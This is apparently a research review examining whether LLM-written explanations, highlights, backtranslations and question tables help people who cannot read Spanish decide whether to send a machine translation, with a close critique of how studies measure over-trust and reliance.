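Afterwards, the physicians said they would most like feedback that gave a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, explained where the errors were, and used types of error that matter in medicine. An LLM explanation could provide all of these. But the physicians also preferred the labels that had missed most of the dangerous errors, so their preferences are a poor guide to what would help them decide.

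### Users who can read both languages

Professional translators can check a highlight against the source, so they should be able to ignore the false ones. Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, tested this with eight translators who corrected machine translations from English into Dutch. Each translator worked on eight texts of about 200 words, half of them news and half biomedical, with two texts in each of four conditions:

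- no help;
- highlights from xCOMET;
- highlights on the words that xTower had changed when correcting the translation;
- xTower highlights with its suggested corrections, which appeared when the translator hovered over them.

None of the aids made the translators significantly faster or improved the overall quality of their work. With only eight participants and one person rating quality, the study could easily have missed a small benefit.

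The aids did seem to help with serious errors. Van Tellingen and colleagues had planted two in each text, such as a changed negation or a serious omission. Professional translators fixed 62.5% of them without help, 90.6% with either set of highlights, and 84.4% with suggested corrections.

The paper's percentages don't match its counts. Eight translators each had two texts per condition, with two errors per text, so each condition gave 32 chances to fix an error. The percentages correspond to 20, 29, 29 and 27 of these. But the paper gives counts of 80, 125, 125 and 121, apparently out of 128, which would mean 97.7% with highlights and 94.5% with corrections. Translators fixed many more errors with highlights than with no help on either set of figures.

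A more serious limitation is that the tools did not find all the planted errors. xCOMET marked 11 of the 16 and xTower marked 10, and the researchers highlighted the rest by hand. The results therefore show what translators do when every serious error is highlighted. If translators fixed 90.6% of the errors xCOMET found and 62.5% of the others, they would fix about 82% of all the errors. The true figure could be lower, because people who expect highlights may read unmarked text less carefully.

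The translators did not notice how much the highlights had helped. Five of the eight felt that the highlights made no difference to finding errors, while seven thought the suggested corrections had helped. Six also believed the corrections had made them faster, although the timings showed no overall gain. The eight translators accepted about half of the suggestions, with individual rates ranging from 27% to 77%.

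Some translators found the highlights distracting, or began to doubt their own knowledge when a text covered an unfamiliar topic. A wrong highlight bothered them less when it came with a correction, because they could treat the correction as a matter of taste. This is relevant to LLM explanations, which often include corrections, but the translators never saw xTower's explanations. A sender who knows no Dutch also couldn't tell whether a correction was only a matter of taste.

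Better highlights might not solve the problem. Van Tellingen and colleagues describe QE4PE, a 2025 study by Sarti and colleagues that compared three kinds of highlights in translations from English into Italian and Dutch: those from xCOMET, those based on the translation model's own uncertainty, and those marking words that multiple human editors had changed. Even the human-based highlights led to little or no overall gain in productivity, and the results varied widely between languages, subjects and individual editors.

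In their study of French speech, Han and colleagues examined how well people learn to predict a system's errors, which they call having a good mental model of it. They compared groups given highlights or no help with a group of 15 who saw the software's transcript of the French. The transcript is implicit feedback, because it shows where the software may have misrecognized the speech but leaves the user to work out whether that affected the translation.

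For each of 16 questions, participants' only task was to choose which sentences to send to a professional. A language model then answered the question from the resulting English text. The transcript group had the highest score, 49.8 points compared with 46.9 without help, and the model answered 68.0% of that group's questions correctly. The highlight group sent too many sentences and had the lowest score. Han and colleagues conclude that transcripts are better than highlights for building a good mental model.

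Their results by level of French make this less clear:

| Level of French | No help | Transcript | Highlights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 39.6 | 34.0 | 41.8 |
| Intermediate | 30.0 | 56.7 | 34.1 |
| Fluent | 71.0 | 54.2 | 43.0 |

The advantage of the transcript comes entirely from people with intermediate French. Fluent speakers did better without it, perhaps because they read the transcript instead of listening carefully. People with basic French, who are closest to the monolingual sender, scored lowest with the transcript and slightly higher with highlights than with no help. Each figure is an average of only four to seven people, so the differences may be due to chance. Still, it is plausible that a French transcript would not much help someone who can barely read French. The highlights had an unfair advantage because xCOMET had a correct English version of each passage, which nobody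 would have in ordinary use.

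## How researchers measure over-trust

The studies of highlights and backtranslation scored people in different ways. A measure can detect over-trust only if it shows how often people follow a wrong translation or a wrong explanation of one, and several common measures cannot show this.

### Trust ratings and agreement

The simplest method is a questionnaire. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, had participants rate statements such as "I think I can trust the AI", while Ki and colleagues asked people whether they would use the feedback again. A high rating alone does not show over-trust, because the explanations may deserve it. Ratings are also only loosely related to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), differences in reported trust accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how much people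 agreed with an AI's advice.

How often people agree with explanations is at least a measure of behavior, but it doesn't show over-trust either. Suppose two people each read 100 explanations, 80 of which are right. The first person agrees with exactly those 80, while the second agrees with 60 of them and all 20 wrong ones. Both agree 80% of the time, but only the second person was misled by the wrong explanations.

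Counting how often people change their minds has a similar flaw, since a change can be for better or worse. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, of which eight reported how often people agreed with the advice and eight reported how often they changed their minds. All 22 also used a measure that accounted for whether the advice was right, because the review excluded studies that did not.

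Agreement with an explanation is hard to define for translations. Ki and colleagues prompted their language model to assess a translation's quality, not to recommend whether to send it. If an explanation describes a translation as accurate but slightly stiff, a sender could reasonably send it or show it to someone bilingual first, and either choice would be consistent with the explanation.

### Accuracy and confidence

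Researchers can score the decision itself if bilingual judges first settle which translations are good enough to send. A decision is right if the user sends a good translation or holds back a bad one. For N translations,

decision accuracy = (number of right decisions) / N.

This is easy to interpret, but it treats sending a bad translation and holding back a good one as equal mistakes. It also ignores how sure people are. The score that Mehandru and colleagues used with physicians, called confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA), does take confidence into account. They took the idea from a 1965 paper by Robert Ebel on scoring tests, and Ki and colleagues adopted it too. If c is the user's confidence in a decision, from 1 to 5,

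CWA = (1/N) × Σ (+c/5 if the decision is right, −c/5 if it is wrong).

CWA runs from −1 to 1. Ki and colleagues treat it as a measure of appropriate reliance, on the grounds that high scores indicate accurate decisions and confidence that matches how often the person is right.

A sender's CWA can rise even when she becomes more confident in her mistakes. Suppose she makes ten decisions, gets seven right, and rates her confidence at 3 every time. Her CWA is (7 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.6)/10, or 0.24. She then reads explanations that change none of her decisions but make her completely sure of all ten. Her CWA rises to (7 − 3)/10, or 0.40, although she is now certain of three mistakes. She could also have reached 0.40 by lowering her confidence to 1 for the three wrong decisions and raising it to 4 for two of the right ones, which would be a real improvement. A rise in CWA without a similar rise in accuracy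 could therefore mean that she is better at judging which decisions are right, or that she is more confident in all of them, including the wrong ones.

### Comparing decisions before and after

Neither score shows what the explanation changed. A sender who holds back a bad translation after reading a warning might have held it back anyway. Schemmer and colleagues therefore had people decide, see the AI's advice, and then decide again. Researchers had long used this procedure to study advice between humans, and 20 of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used some version of it.

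Schemmer and colleagues calculate two rates from the pairs of decisions:

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the advice was right, the share in which the person changed to the right decision.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases in which the person was right at first and the advice was wrong, the share in which the person kept the right decision.

Someone who always follows the advice scores 1 on the first rate and 0 on the second, and someone who never follows it scores the reverse. A person must score well on both to show that they can tell right advice from wrong. Self-reliance is weaker evidence of this ability in translation, because a sender who reads no Spanish may be right at first only by luck and may then reject a false explanation out of stubbornness.

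Ki and colleagues adapted the scheme to translation by leaving out whether the feedback was right. They count changing from right to wrong as over-reliance, staying wrong as under-reliance, and staying or becoming right as appropriate reliance.

An older approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, ignores the user's first decision and checks only whether the final decision follows correct advice or rejects incorrect advice. Fok and Weld (2023) note in *In Search of Verifiability* that the literature does not define appropriate reliance well, and the table shows how differently the three schemes classify each possible case. An explanation counts as correct here if it points towards the correct decision.

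| First decision | Explanation | Final decision | Schemmer's scheme | Adapted to translation | Traditional view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Not counted | Under-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Not counted | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Under-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate |
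| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Over-reliance | Over-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate | Appropriate | Appropriate |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Not counted | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
| Right | Right | Right | Not counted | Appropriate | Appropriate |

The first row is the most worrying for translation. Suppose the sender thinks the clinic message looks fine in Spanish, reads a false reassurance and sends the message. The adapted scheme classes her as under-reliant, as if she had ignored good advice.

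Schemmer and colleagues leave this case out because she might have sent the message anyway. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) likewise holds that when the first decision and the advice agree, the outcome doesn't show whether the person relied on the advice. That is a fair objection to calling the case over-reliance, but leaving it out hides any harm that false reassurance does by stopping people from reconsidering. It also excludes many of the cases that matter here, since false reassurance will often confirm a mistake the user has already made.

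A control group could help show whether false reassurance keeps people from changing their minds about a bad translation. This group would see the same translation again without an explanation. If they changed their minds more often than people who were reassured, the reassurance probably had that effect. A rise in confidence after false reassurance would also suggest this, but would not prove that the person would otherwise have changed the decision.

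The adapted scheme also counts every correct final decision as "appropriate reliance", which makes that measure the same as decision accuracy after feedback. Its "over-reliance" combines holding back a good message after a false criticism with sending a bad one after a false reassurance. Ki and colleagues separate good and bad translations in an appendix, but they label a good translation that the user holds back a "false positive", a term that would more often mean a bad translation that the user accepts.

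None of the three schemes deals well with an explanation that correctly identifies a translation as bad but gives the wrong reason. The schemes count the explanation as right because it supports the right decision, even if all the information it gives the sender about the Spanish is false. Raees and Papangelis describe an extension by Morrison and colleagues that evaluates the explanation separately from the AI's answer.

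### False trust depends on how many outputs are wrong

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, use a measure that needs no first decision. They studied people judging a language model's answers to science and mathematics problems, and defined false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong:

false trust = (wrong answers accepted) / (all answers accepted).

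For translations, false trust is the share of the messages a user sends that are badly translated. This matters to the recipient, who sees only what the user decides to send. But false trust depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all translations that are bad. A user who sends everything has a false trust of 50% when half the translations are bad and 5% when one in twenty is, despite being no more careful in the second case.

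The same is true of someone who can partly tell good from bad. If b is the share of translations that are bad, and the user accepts a share R of the good ones and a share W of the bad ones, then

false trust = bW / (bW + (1 − b)R).

False trust, the share of accepted translations that are bad, depends on how many bad translations the test set contains. A user who accepts 80% of good translations and 40% of bad ones has a false trust of 33% when half the translations are bad, but only 2.6% when one in twenty is. A user who accepts everything in the second set has a false trust of 5%, which is still far lower than the more discerning user's 33% on the first.

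Palod and colleagues made half the answers in their study wrong. This is a sensible way to compare explanations, because if the AI were nearly always right, false trust would be rare and every kind of explanation would seem to work well. But the resulting percentages don't predict how many bad messages people would send in ordinary use. In the hospital study of Spanish translations, 2% of sentences had harmful errors, so even a physician who approved every sentence would have a false trust rate of only about 2%, counting harmful errors alone.

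Users can also lower their false trust by accepting very few answers. Palod and colleagues remark that a user who judged every answer wrong would have the lowest score. The formula would actually divide zero by zero in that case, but a user who accepted one right answer and rejected everything else would score 0%.

False trust can fall even as people accept more wrong outputs. Suppose half of a set of translations are bad, and a user accepts 60% of the good ones and 50% of the bad ones. After reading explanations, the user accepts 80% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. False trust falls from 45% to 43% because the user accepts more additional good translations than additional bad ones. This happened with one kind of explanation that Palod and colleagues tested.

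### Accepting more or telling them apart

Explanations can make people more willing to accept any output, or they can improve discrimination, the ability to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Accuracy alone may not distinguish these two effects.

Suppose Dana and Ruth, who cannot read the target language, each judge 100 translations, 80 good and 20 bad. At first, each sends 60% of the good ones and 60% of the bad ones. They then judge the same translations again with explanations.

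| | Both, before | Dana, after | Ruth, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good translations sent | 48 of 80 (60%) | 64 of 80 (80%) | 56 of 80 (70%) |
| Bad translations sent | 12 of 20 (60%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |
| Decision accuracy | 56% | 68% | 68% |
| False trust | 20% | 20% | 12.5% |

Dana and Ruth both improve their accuracy by 12 points, but Dana has learned nothing about which translations are bad. She is more willing to send any translation, and this raises her accuracy only because most of them are good. Ruth sends more of the good translations and fewer of the bad ones. Dana ends up sending eight more good translations than Ruth and eight more bad ones. Accuracy gives these two differences equal weight, which would be wrong if the messages were about medicine.

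Published gains can be ambiguous in the same way. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports that explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another, but warns against reading this as evidence that people could tell correct advice from incorrect. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the advice did not differ significantly between correct and incorrect advice.

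An even mix of good and bad translations removes part of the problem. Accuracy then equals 50% plus half the gap between the acceptance rates for good and bad translations, so Dana would score 50% and Ruth 65%. But users with the same accuracy can still make very different mistakes. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people reached 60.4% accuracy with each of two kinds of explanation. With the first, they accepted 75.0% of right answers and 54.0% of wrong ones, and with the second, 67.7% and 46.9%. The gaps are nearly identical, so people told right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but they accepted answers more readily with the first kind.

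Studies should report separately how often users accept correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. Readers can use these two rates to calculate accuracy and false trust for any proportion of wrong outputs, but they cannot work out the two rates from accuracy alone.

Researchers can't tell from the two rates for translations alone whether someone trusts the explanations too much. Suppose the explanations were rightly positive about 56 of the good translations and wrongly negative about the other 24, while they were rightly negative about 12 of the bad ones and wrongly positive about the other eight. Ruth could have produced her results by following every explanation, including the 32 that were wrong. To measure over-trust, researchers would also have to report how often she followed the right explanations and how often she followed the wrong ones.

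## An experiment with users who do not know Spanish

The example of the sender with the Spanish-speaking neighbour comes from what appears to be the only experiment on whether LLM explanations help people decide whether to use a translation they cannot read. Ki and colleagues published it in November 2025 at the Conference on Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing (EMNLP). People who read explanations made slightly better decisions than they had made without help. They also abandoned correct decisions more often than people who saw highlights, backtranslations or question-answer tables.

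### Twenty sentences, judged twice

Ki and colleagues recruited 73 people in the United States who read English easily and knew little or no Spanish. Each participant saw 20 English sentences about COVID-19 with Spanish translations. For each pair, they chose between "safe to share as-is" and "needs bilingual review before sharing", and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the same pair with one kind of feedback and answered both questions again.

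The researchers randomly assigned each person to one kind of feedback for the whole task. They excluded one participant who failed both attention checks, which left 72 people, 18 in each group. Everyone earned $5, and the 25 people who got more than 70% of their decisions right earned another $2.

The screening admitted people who understood no Spanish and people who could read some words and very simple sentences. These were levels 1 and 2 on the scale participants used to rate their Spanish, and the average rating was 1.83. If everyone was at one of these two levels, about five in six knew some words. Spanish also shares many words with English, so a participant could sometimes guess that a translation had gone wrong. Before any feedback, the four groups together approved 73% of the good translations and 49% of the bad ones, so they could already tell them apart to some extent.

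The Spanish sentences were human translations, and the researchers had introduced errors into some of them. Five bilingual annotators judged 40 of the sentences using the same two options as the participants. Their agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.449 (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect). Ki and colleagues kept 20 sentences on which the annotators mostly agreed. Below, "good" translations are the ten that a majority called safe to share, and "bad" translations are the ten that a majority wanted reviewed.

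The bilingual annotators were unanimous about the good translations, but on average about one in five would have let a bad one through. The experiment left out most of the sentences that bilinguals found hard to judge, where a sender might most want help.

Five of the good translations had no planted error, and the other five each had a harmless one: two synonyms, two changes of word order and a spelling mistake. Of the bad translations, six had an altered meaning, two left something out, one had a harmful addition, and one had an added intensifier. The dataset classes the added intensifier as a minor error, but the bilinguals thought it needed review.

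### What the explanations looked like

The explanations came from Llama 3.3 70B, an open model by Meta. The prompt instructed the model to evaluate the quality of the Spanish translation and explain its evaluation in fewer than three sentences. It included no list of error types, definitions of severity or worked examples, and it did not mention the neighbour or the decision to share. The average explanation was 46 words long.

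The paper prints one example. In the English sentence, most reported cases in children are mild or moderate, though a significant fraction get pneumonia. In the Spanish translation, the cases are "leves a críticos" ("mild to critical") and the pneumonia is "severa neumonía" ("severe pneumonia"). The explanation describes the translation as mostly accurate and recommends removing "severa", but does not mention "críticos".

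A sender who held this message back would decide correctly, but with half the information. If she deleted "severa" and sent the rest, her neighbour would still read that children's cases range up to critical. She could have compared "mild or severe" in the backtranslation with "mild or moderate" herself. One participant who used the question table recalled finding it helpful in this kind of case, when one answer was mild and the other severe.

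### Six points, not nine

All four groups improved. The table gives the share of correct decisions and the confidence-weighted accuracy (CWA). The last row shows a separate group of 18 people who judged every sentence twice without feedback.

| Feedback | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Gain, in points | CWA before | CWA after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 0.593 | 0.647 | 5.4 | 0.156 | 0.239 |
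| LLM explanation | 0.634 | 0.693 | 5.9 | 0.232 | 0.353 |
| Backtranslation | 0.603 | 0.716 | 11.3 | 0.188 | 0.388 |
| Question-answer table | 0.659 | 0.765 | 10.6 | 0.282 | 0.488 |
| None | 0.613 | 0.605 | −0.8 | 0.182 | 0.172 |

The group without feedback did not improve, so the gains probably do not come from seeing a sentence twice. But Ki and colleagues ran that group as an additional study instead of randomly assigning people to it along with the others.

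The paper reports a 9.31% improvement from explanations. This figure is relative (0.059 is 9.31% of 0.634), and the actual gain is about six percentage points. The same sentence reports an average improvement of 8.32% across all four kinds of feedback, but that figure is in percentage points. Someone comparing the two would think that explanations did better than average, when they did worse (5.9 points against 8.3).

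Ki and colleagues report that the gain was statistically significant for explanations but not for highlights. The two gains differ by only half a point, so the difference in significance is no reason to think that explanations worked better.

They also observe that CWA rose more than accuracy, by an average of 15.3 hundredths against 8.32 percentage points, and take this as a sign that feedback improved well-calibrated confidence more than accuracy alone. But CWA runs from −1 to 1, while accuracy runs from 0 to 1. If someone corrects a wrong decision and is fully confident both times, CWA for that decision rises by 2 and accuracy by 1. An 8.3-point gain in accuracy could therefore raise CWA by up to 16.6 hundredths without any change in confidence, which is more than the rise they found.

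### Which decisions changed

The table shows how often each combination of first and second decision occurred, using counts from an appendix to the paper. "Sent" means that the participant chose "safe to share as-is", and "held back" means that they asked for bilingual review.

| | Highlights | Explanation | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Good translations** | | | | |
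| Sent both times | 113 | 100 | 115 | 123 |
| Held back, then sent | 23 | 24 | 31 | 29 |
| Sent, then held back | 20 | 31 | 10 | 16 |
| Held back both times | 26 | 25 | 24 | 11 |
| **Bad translations** | | | | |
| Held back both times | 67 | 78 | 75 | 86 |
| Sent, then held back | 29 | 45 | 37 | 39 |
| Held back, then sent | 16 | 17 | 16 | 12 |
| Sent both times | 66 | 40 | 52 | 44 |

In each group, 18 people judged 20 sentences, making 360 decisions after feedback. The totals below are calculated from the counts in the paper's appendix, and they differ slightly from the averages in the paper. For example, 247 of the 360 decisions after explanations were right, or 68.6%, while the paper reports 69.3%. The counts for highlights and question tables also don't split into 180 good and 180 bad translations, as they should, so the appendix probably contains a few small errors.

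| | Highlights | Explanation | Backtranslation | Question table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 52 | 69 | 68 | 68 |
| Changed from right to wrong | 36 | 48 | 26 | 28 |
| Good translations sent, before → after | 133 → 136 | 131 → 124 | 125 → 146 | 139 → 152 |
| Bad translations held back, before → after | 83 → 96 | 95 → 123 | 91 → 112 | 98 → 125 |

Participants corrected as many mistakes with explanations as with backtranslations or question tables, but the net gain was smaller because they also abandoned right decisions more often. Out of 20 decisions, the average participant with explanations corrected 3.8 and changed 2.7 from right to wrong. With backtranslation, the average participant also corrected 3.8 but changed only 1.4 from right to wrong.

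Of the 48 harmful changes after explanations, 31 held back a good translation and 17 sent a bad one. The number of bad translations sent was similar after backtranslation and after highlights, at 16 each, and slightly lower after question tables, at 12. Explanations stand out for how often people held back good translations they had been ready to send. This happened only 10 times after backtranslation. The paper states that over-reliance was higher for good translations than for bad ones in every group, but the backtranslation group made 10 harmful changes on good translations and 16 on bad ones.

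Explanations reduced over-trust in the translations. Before reading the explanations, participants were ready to send 85 of the 180 bad translations, and afterwards they sent 57. That is about as many as with question tables (56) and fewer than with backtranslation (68) or highlights (82). Participants also sent slightly fewer good translations after reading explanations, 124 instead of 131. This drop could easily be due to chance, since 31 decisions changed from sending to not sending and 24 changed the other way. The drop for bad translations is much less likely to be due to chance, since 45 decisions changed to not sending and only 17 to sending.

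The evidence about trust in the explanation is less direct. Some of the 48 harmful changes probably came from over-trust in an explanation, and the 31 good translations held back suggest that people mostly believed criticism they should have ignored. Some of these changes must also have been ordinary wavering, but the backtranslation group's 10 harmful changes suggest that most were not. The counts also exclude cases where false reassurance kept someone from reconsidering. Those cases would be among the 40 bad translations that participants sent both times, along with cases where someone ignored a correct warning.

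Half of the translations in the experiment were bad, which made explanations look more useful than they may be in practice. If only 50 in every 1,000 messages were bad and people reacted at the same rates as in the experiment, explanations would stop about 8 more bad messages but also hold up about 37 more good ones. Backtranslation would stop about 6 more bad messages and let about 111 more good ones through. If both kinds of mistake matter equally, explanations would improve decisions only where more than one translation in five is bad.

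This projection depends heavily on the small drop from 131 to 124. Using the paper's own average for the good translations would roughly halve the 37. People might also read explanations differently if they rarely encountered a bad translation. Holding a message back had no downside in the experiment, whereas a real sender has to find someone bilingual.

### Liked as much as the better aids

After the task, participants rated how much mental effort the feedback took, how helpful it was and whether they would use it again. The last rating is the paper's measure of trust.

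| Feedback | Mental burden (1–7) | Helpfulness (1–5) | Would use again (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 4.94 | 3.83 | 3.89 |
| LLM explanation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.11 |
| Backtranslation | 4.06 | 4.39 | 4.06 |
| Question-answer table | 4.00 | 4.39 | 4.22 |

According to the abstract, question tables received the highest ratings for helpfulness and trust, but they tied for first place on helpfulness with explanations and backtranslation. Their lead over explanations on the last question was also tiny, with an average of 4.22 against 4.11. With 18 people in each group, that is a difference of two points in total, which one participant's answer could account for.

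People who read explanations evidently did not notice how many right decisions they were giving up. They found explanations as helpful as the backtranslation group found backtranslations, although their accuracy improved only half as much. Each person used only one kind of feedback, so nobody could compare different kinds, and the published procedure does not mention telling participants whether their decisions were right.

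Their comments fit this. Four participants valued explanations for showing exactly what was correct or incorrect. One wrote: "Gave me the answers. I don't know Spanish." Someone who treats an explanation as the answer has little reason to check it against anything else. People in the question-table group wrote more about comparing the words and going back to a phrase when two answers differed.

One person in the highlights group complained that marks on Spanish words were useless without the words' meanings. Another thought only people who already knew Spanish could benefit from them. Ki and colleagues suggest that highlights were more tiring because they appeared only on the Spanish text.

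### Were the explanations right?

The researchers say they balanced the error rates of the four kinds of feedback, but they do not report in the main text how many explanations were right.

An appendix gives estimates of how often each type of feedback implied the right decision. For the explanations, the researchers prompted a language model to choose between the two options that participants had, then checked by hand that the result was a reasonable approximation. Explanations implied the right decision for an estimated 10 of the 20 sentences, compared with 9 for highlights, 11 for backtranslation and 9 for question tables.

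Half the translations were good and half were bad, so a coin toss would be right about half the time. Participants who read the explanations got 69% of their decisions right. They corrected about half of their initial mistakes (69 of 134) and changed about a fifth of their initially right decisions to wrong ones (48 of 226). If they had blindly followed a coin toss, they would have changed equal shares of both.

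Participants may have recognised some of the wrong explanations, since they could see the Spanish and knew a few words of it. They may also have been more willing to change decisions they already doubted. It is at least as likely that the estimate is too crude, because a language model's choice between the two options does not show how people would interpret a vague explanation.

If 10 of the 20 explanations were wrong, the 18 participants saw a wrong explanation 180 times in all. They made 113 wrong decisions after feedback, so they followed wrong explanations at most 113 times out of 180, or 63%. The true share could be anywhere below that, because the paper does not identify which explanations were wrong. Anyone with the individual responses could narrow the range by having bilinguals judge each explanation.

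That judgment would have to separate whether the explanation was true from whether it supported the right decision. Five of the good translations contained a real but harmless error. An explanation that mentioned the spelling mistake would be true, but it might still persuade someone to hold back a translation that all five bilinguals thought safe. That person would be giving too much weight to a trivial fault, probably because the explanation left out how little it mattered.

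The claim that all four kinds of feedback were about equally accurate is also doubtful. Ki and colleagues scored how well each backtranslation matched the Spanish and sorted the sentences by that score. An excellent backtranslation of a bad Spanish sentence would match it closely, so this method would count it as implying "safe to share", even though anyone who compared it with the English could see the error. Backtranslation may therefore have given participants much better information than 11 right out of 20 suggests, and this alone could explain why it did better than explanations.

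### How firm the ranking is

Ki and colleagues conclude that question tables were significantly better than explanations, with 76.5% accuracy against 69.3%. However, the question-table group was already 2.5 points ahead before seeing any feedback, which is about a third of the final 7.2-point difference.

The 7.2 points are also less certain than they look. A standard error measures how much an average would vary if researchers repeated a study with new participants. For a proportion p based on n independent decisions it is

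√(p(1 − p)/n).

With p = 0.693 and n = 360, this gives 0.024, which matches the standard error listed for explanations in the appendix. (The main text gives 0.042 for the same average, probably by mistake, since that is the appendix's figure for CWA.) But the 360 decisions came from only 18 people, and one person's decisions tend to be similar because some people are trusting and others are cautious, so they carry less information than 360 decisions by 360 people.

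The paper reports comparing the groups with a mixed-effects model, which can account for this, but its standard errors do not appear to. The 95% confidence intervals are wider than those errors imply and seem to be calculated with each participant as one observation. They are 63.1% to 75.6% for explanations and 68.3% to 84.7% for question tables. The overlap does not prove that the two groups are equal. A rough calculation from the intervals' widths puts the advantage of question tables between −3 and 17 points, so it could be large or zero. The interval printed for backtranslation cannot be used because it repeats the one for question tables and is not centred on the backtranslation average.

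The evidence that explanations helped is weaker than the evidence for backtranslation. With explanations, users changed their decisions for the better 69 times and for the worse 48 times, compared with 68 and 26 times with backtranslation. If all these changes were independent, the gain from explanations would be right at the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the gain from backtranslation would be far beyond it.

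Ki and colleagues attribute the ranking to the difference between explicit and implicit feedback. In their view, people decide better when they interpret the material themselves than when an AI system tells them what to think. This may be right, but the four aids differed in other ways. Both implicit aids relied on Google Translate to turn the Spanish back into English, while a Llama model with a short prompt wrote the explanations. A better model or a better prompt might have closed the gap while keeping the feedback just as explicit.

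The question table also gave users some explicit guidance about where to look, because the software coloured the answers orange when they were the same or very similar and blue when they differed. One participant described double-checking the phrase whenever the statement was blue. The colours may explain part of the effect that the paper credits to users' own comparisons. If so, the result would support feedback that directs people to a place and lets them see the evidence there, rather than purely implicit feedback.

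### Beyond these twenty sentences

All the errors were synthetic and were planted in human translations, so a backtranslation probably read much like the English except at the error. Real machine translations can contain several small oddities at once, and so can their backtranslations. This may be why the physicians studied by Mehandru and colleagues gained no significant benefit overall from backtranslations of real Chinese output, though they caught more of the dangerous errors with them. Planted errors may also have made the explanations more effective, but less so if the model tended to find fault with good translations anyway.

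Ki and colleagues expect their findings to carry over to other languages because translation quality was not a major factor. This seems too confident, since their participants could recognise some Spanish words and use them to check an explanation, at least a little. An English speaker usually couldn't do this with Chinese or Arabic, and might follow wrong explanations more often or refuse to rely on any.

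Another limitation is the model, Llama 3.3 70B, which is far behind the models of 2026. Several of those find most of the serious errors that a professional linguist marks. Their explanations would probably be right more often, so following them would help users more. But users would not necessarily be better at catching the wrong explanations, and might be worse at it if they encountered them less often.

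Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment. Xiao and colleagues, a team that includes Ki and Carpuat, presented the museum study at the same conference but did not test explanations. They suggest that tasks like theirs could help train people to use machine translation, because visitors who had experienced the effect of an error reconsidered whether to rely on the translator. In the same way, participants who learned after each sentence whether they had decided correctly might begin to notice which kinds of criticism in the explanations to ignore.

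A more recent study, *Ouvia* (2026), has a better way of producing realistic material. Two participants role-play a spoken exchange through a speech translation system. The opening message is 40 to 60 words long and contains details such as names or quantities that the system has to get right. A third person, who knows both languages, independently judges the translation, and the original speaker then answers a survey about it. *Ouvia* measures reliance by asking speakers whether they would depend on the output in practice, so it records intentions rather than decisions. But its translations and errors come from a real system, and a natural next step would be to add explanations before the final survey.

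The neighbour's side also remains untested. Ki and colleagues sketch a version of the experiment for people who read only Spanish and receive a translation from English. These readers could not use a backtranslation on its own, because it would be in English. The question table would need questions based on a backtranslation, and the model would have to write the explanation in Spanish. Of the aids that use words, the explanation would need the least adaptation. Readers could judge the Spanish but would have to trust the explanation's account of the English.

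## Whether explanations help people judge other model answers

Many studies have tested how LLM explanations affect whether people accept a language model's answer to a question, but few have tested how they affect whether people use a translation. The most informative studies compare showing an answer alone with showing the same answer plus an explanation, and measure separately how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones.

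The worry behind these studies predates chatbots. In *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues examined whether explanations help a person and an AI make better decisions together than either makes alone. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, explanations made people agree with the AI more often, whether or not it was correct.

### More agreement with right and wrong answers

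In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight hard yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. For each question, participants saw an answer from a fictional language model called Theta, which was wrong half the time. Some answers came alone, and others came with an explanation, three clickable sources, or both. ChatGPT wrote the explanations after the researchers told it which answer to defend.

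A participant accepted an answer by giving the same one as Theta. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

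Without sources, explanations raised acceptance of right answers by 11 points and of wrong answers by 4.6. Kim and colleagues do not report a significant difference between the two increases, so the gap is weak evidence that explanations helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Acceptance of wrong answers also had less room to rise because it started high. The researchers had chosen questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot answered correctly, so people often already believed the wrong answer.

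Explanations also made people less curious. Participants wanted to ask a follow-up question 65.3% of the time when a wrong answer came alone, but only 27.6% of the time when it came with an explanation. A sender who loses interest in the same way is less likely to look for someone bilingual.

*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar rise in agreement on a different kind of task. Each of the 320 participants predicted, for 20 real cases, either whether a student had passed a course or whether a person earned more than a certain income. For each case, they saw a table of facts, such as the student's absences and study time, and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. A quarter of the participants saw the prediction alone. The others also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive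 or extremely persuasive style.

The researchers measured reliance by how often people gave the same answer as GPT-4o. Neutral explanations raised reliance significantly, but the effect weakened as the explanations became more persuasive, perhaps because people found the extreme ones unconvincing. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups.

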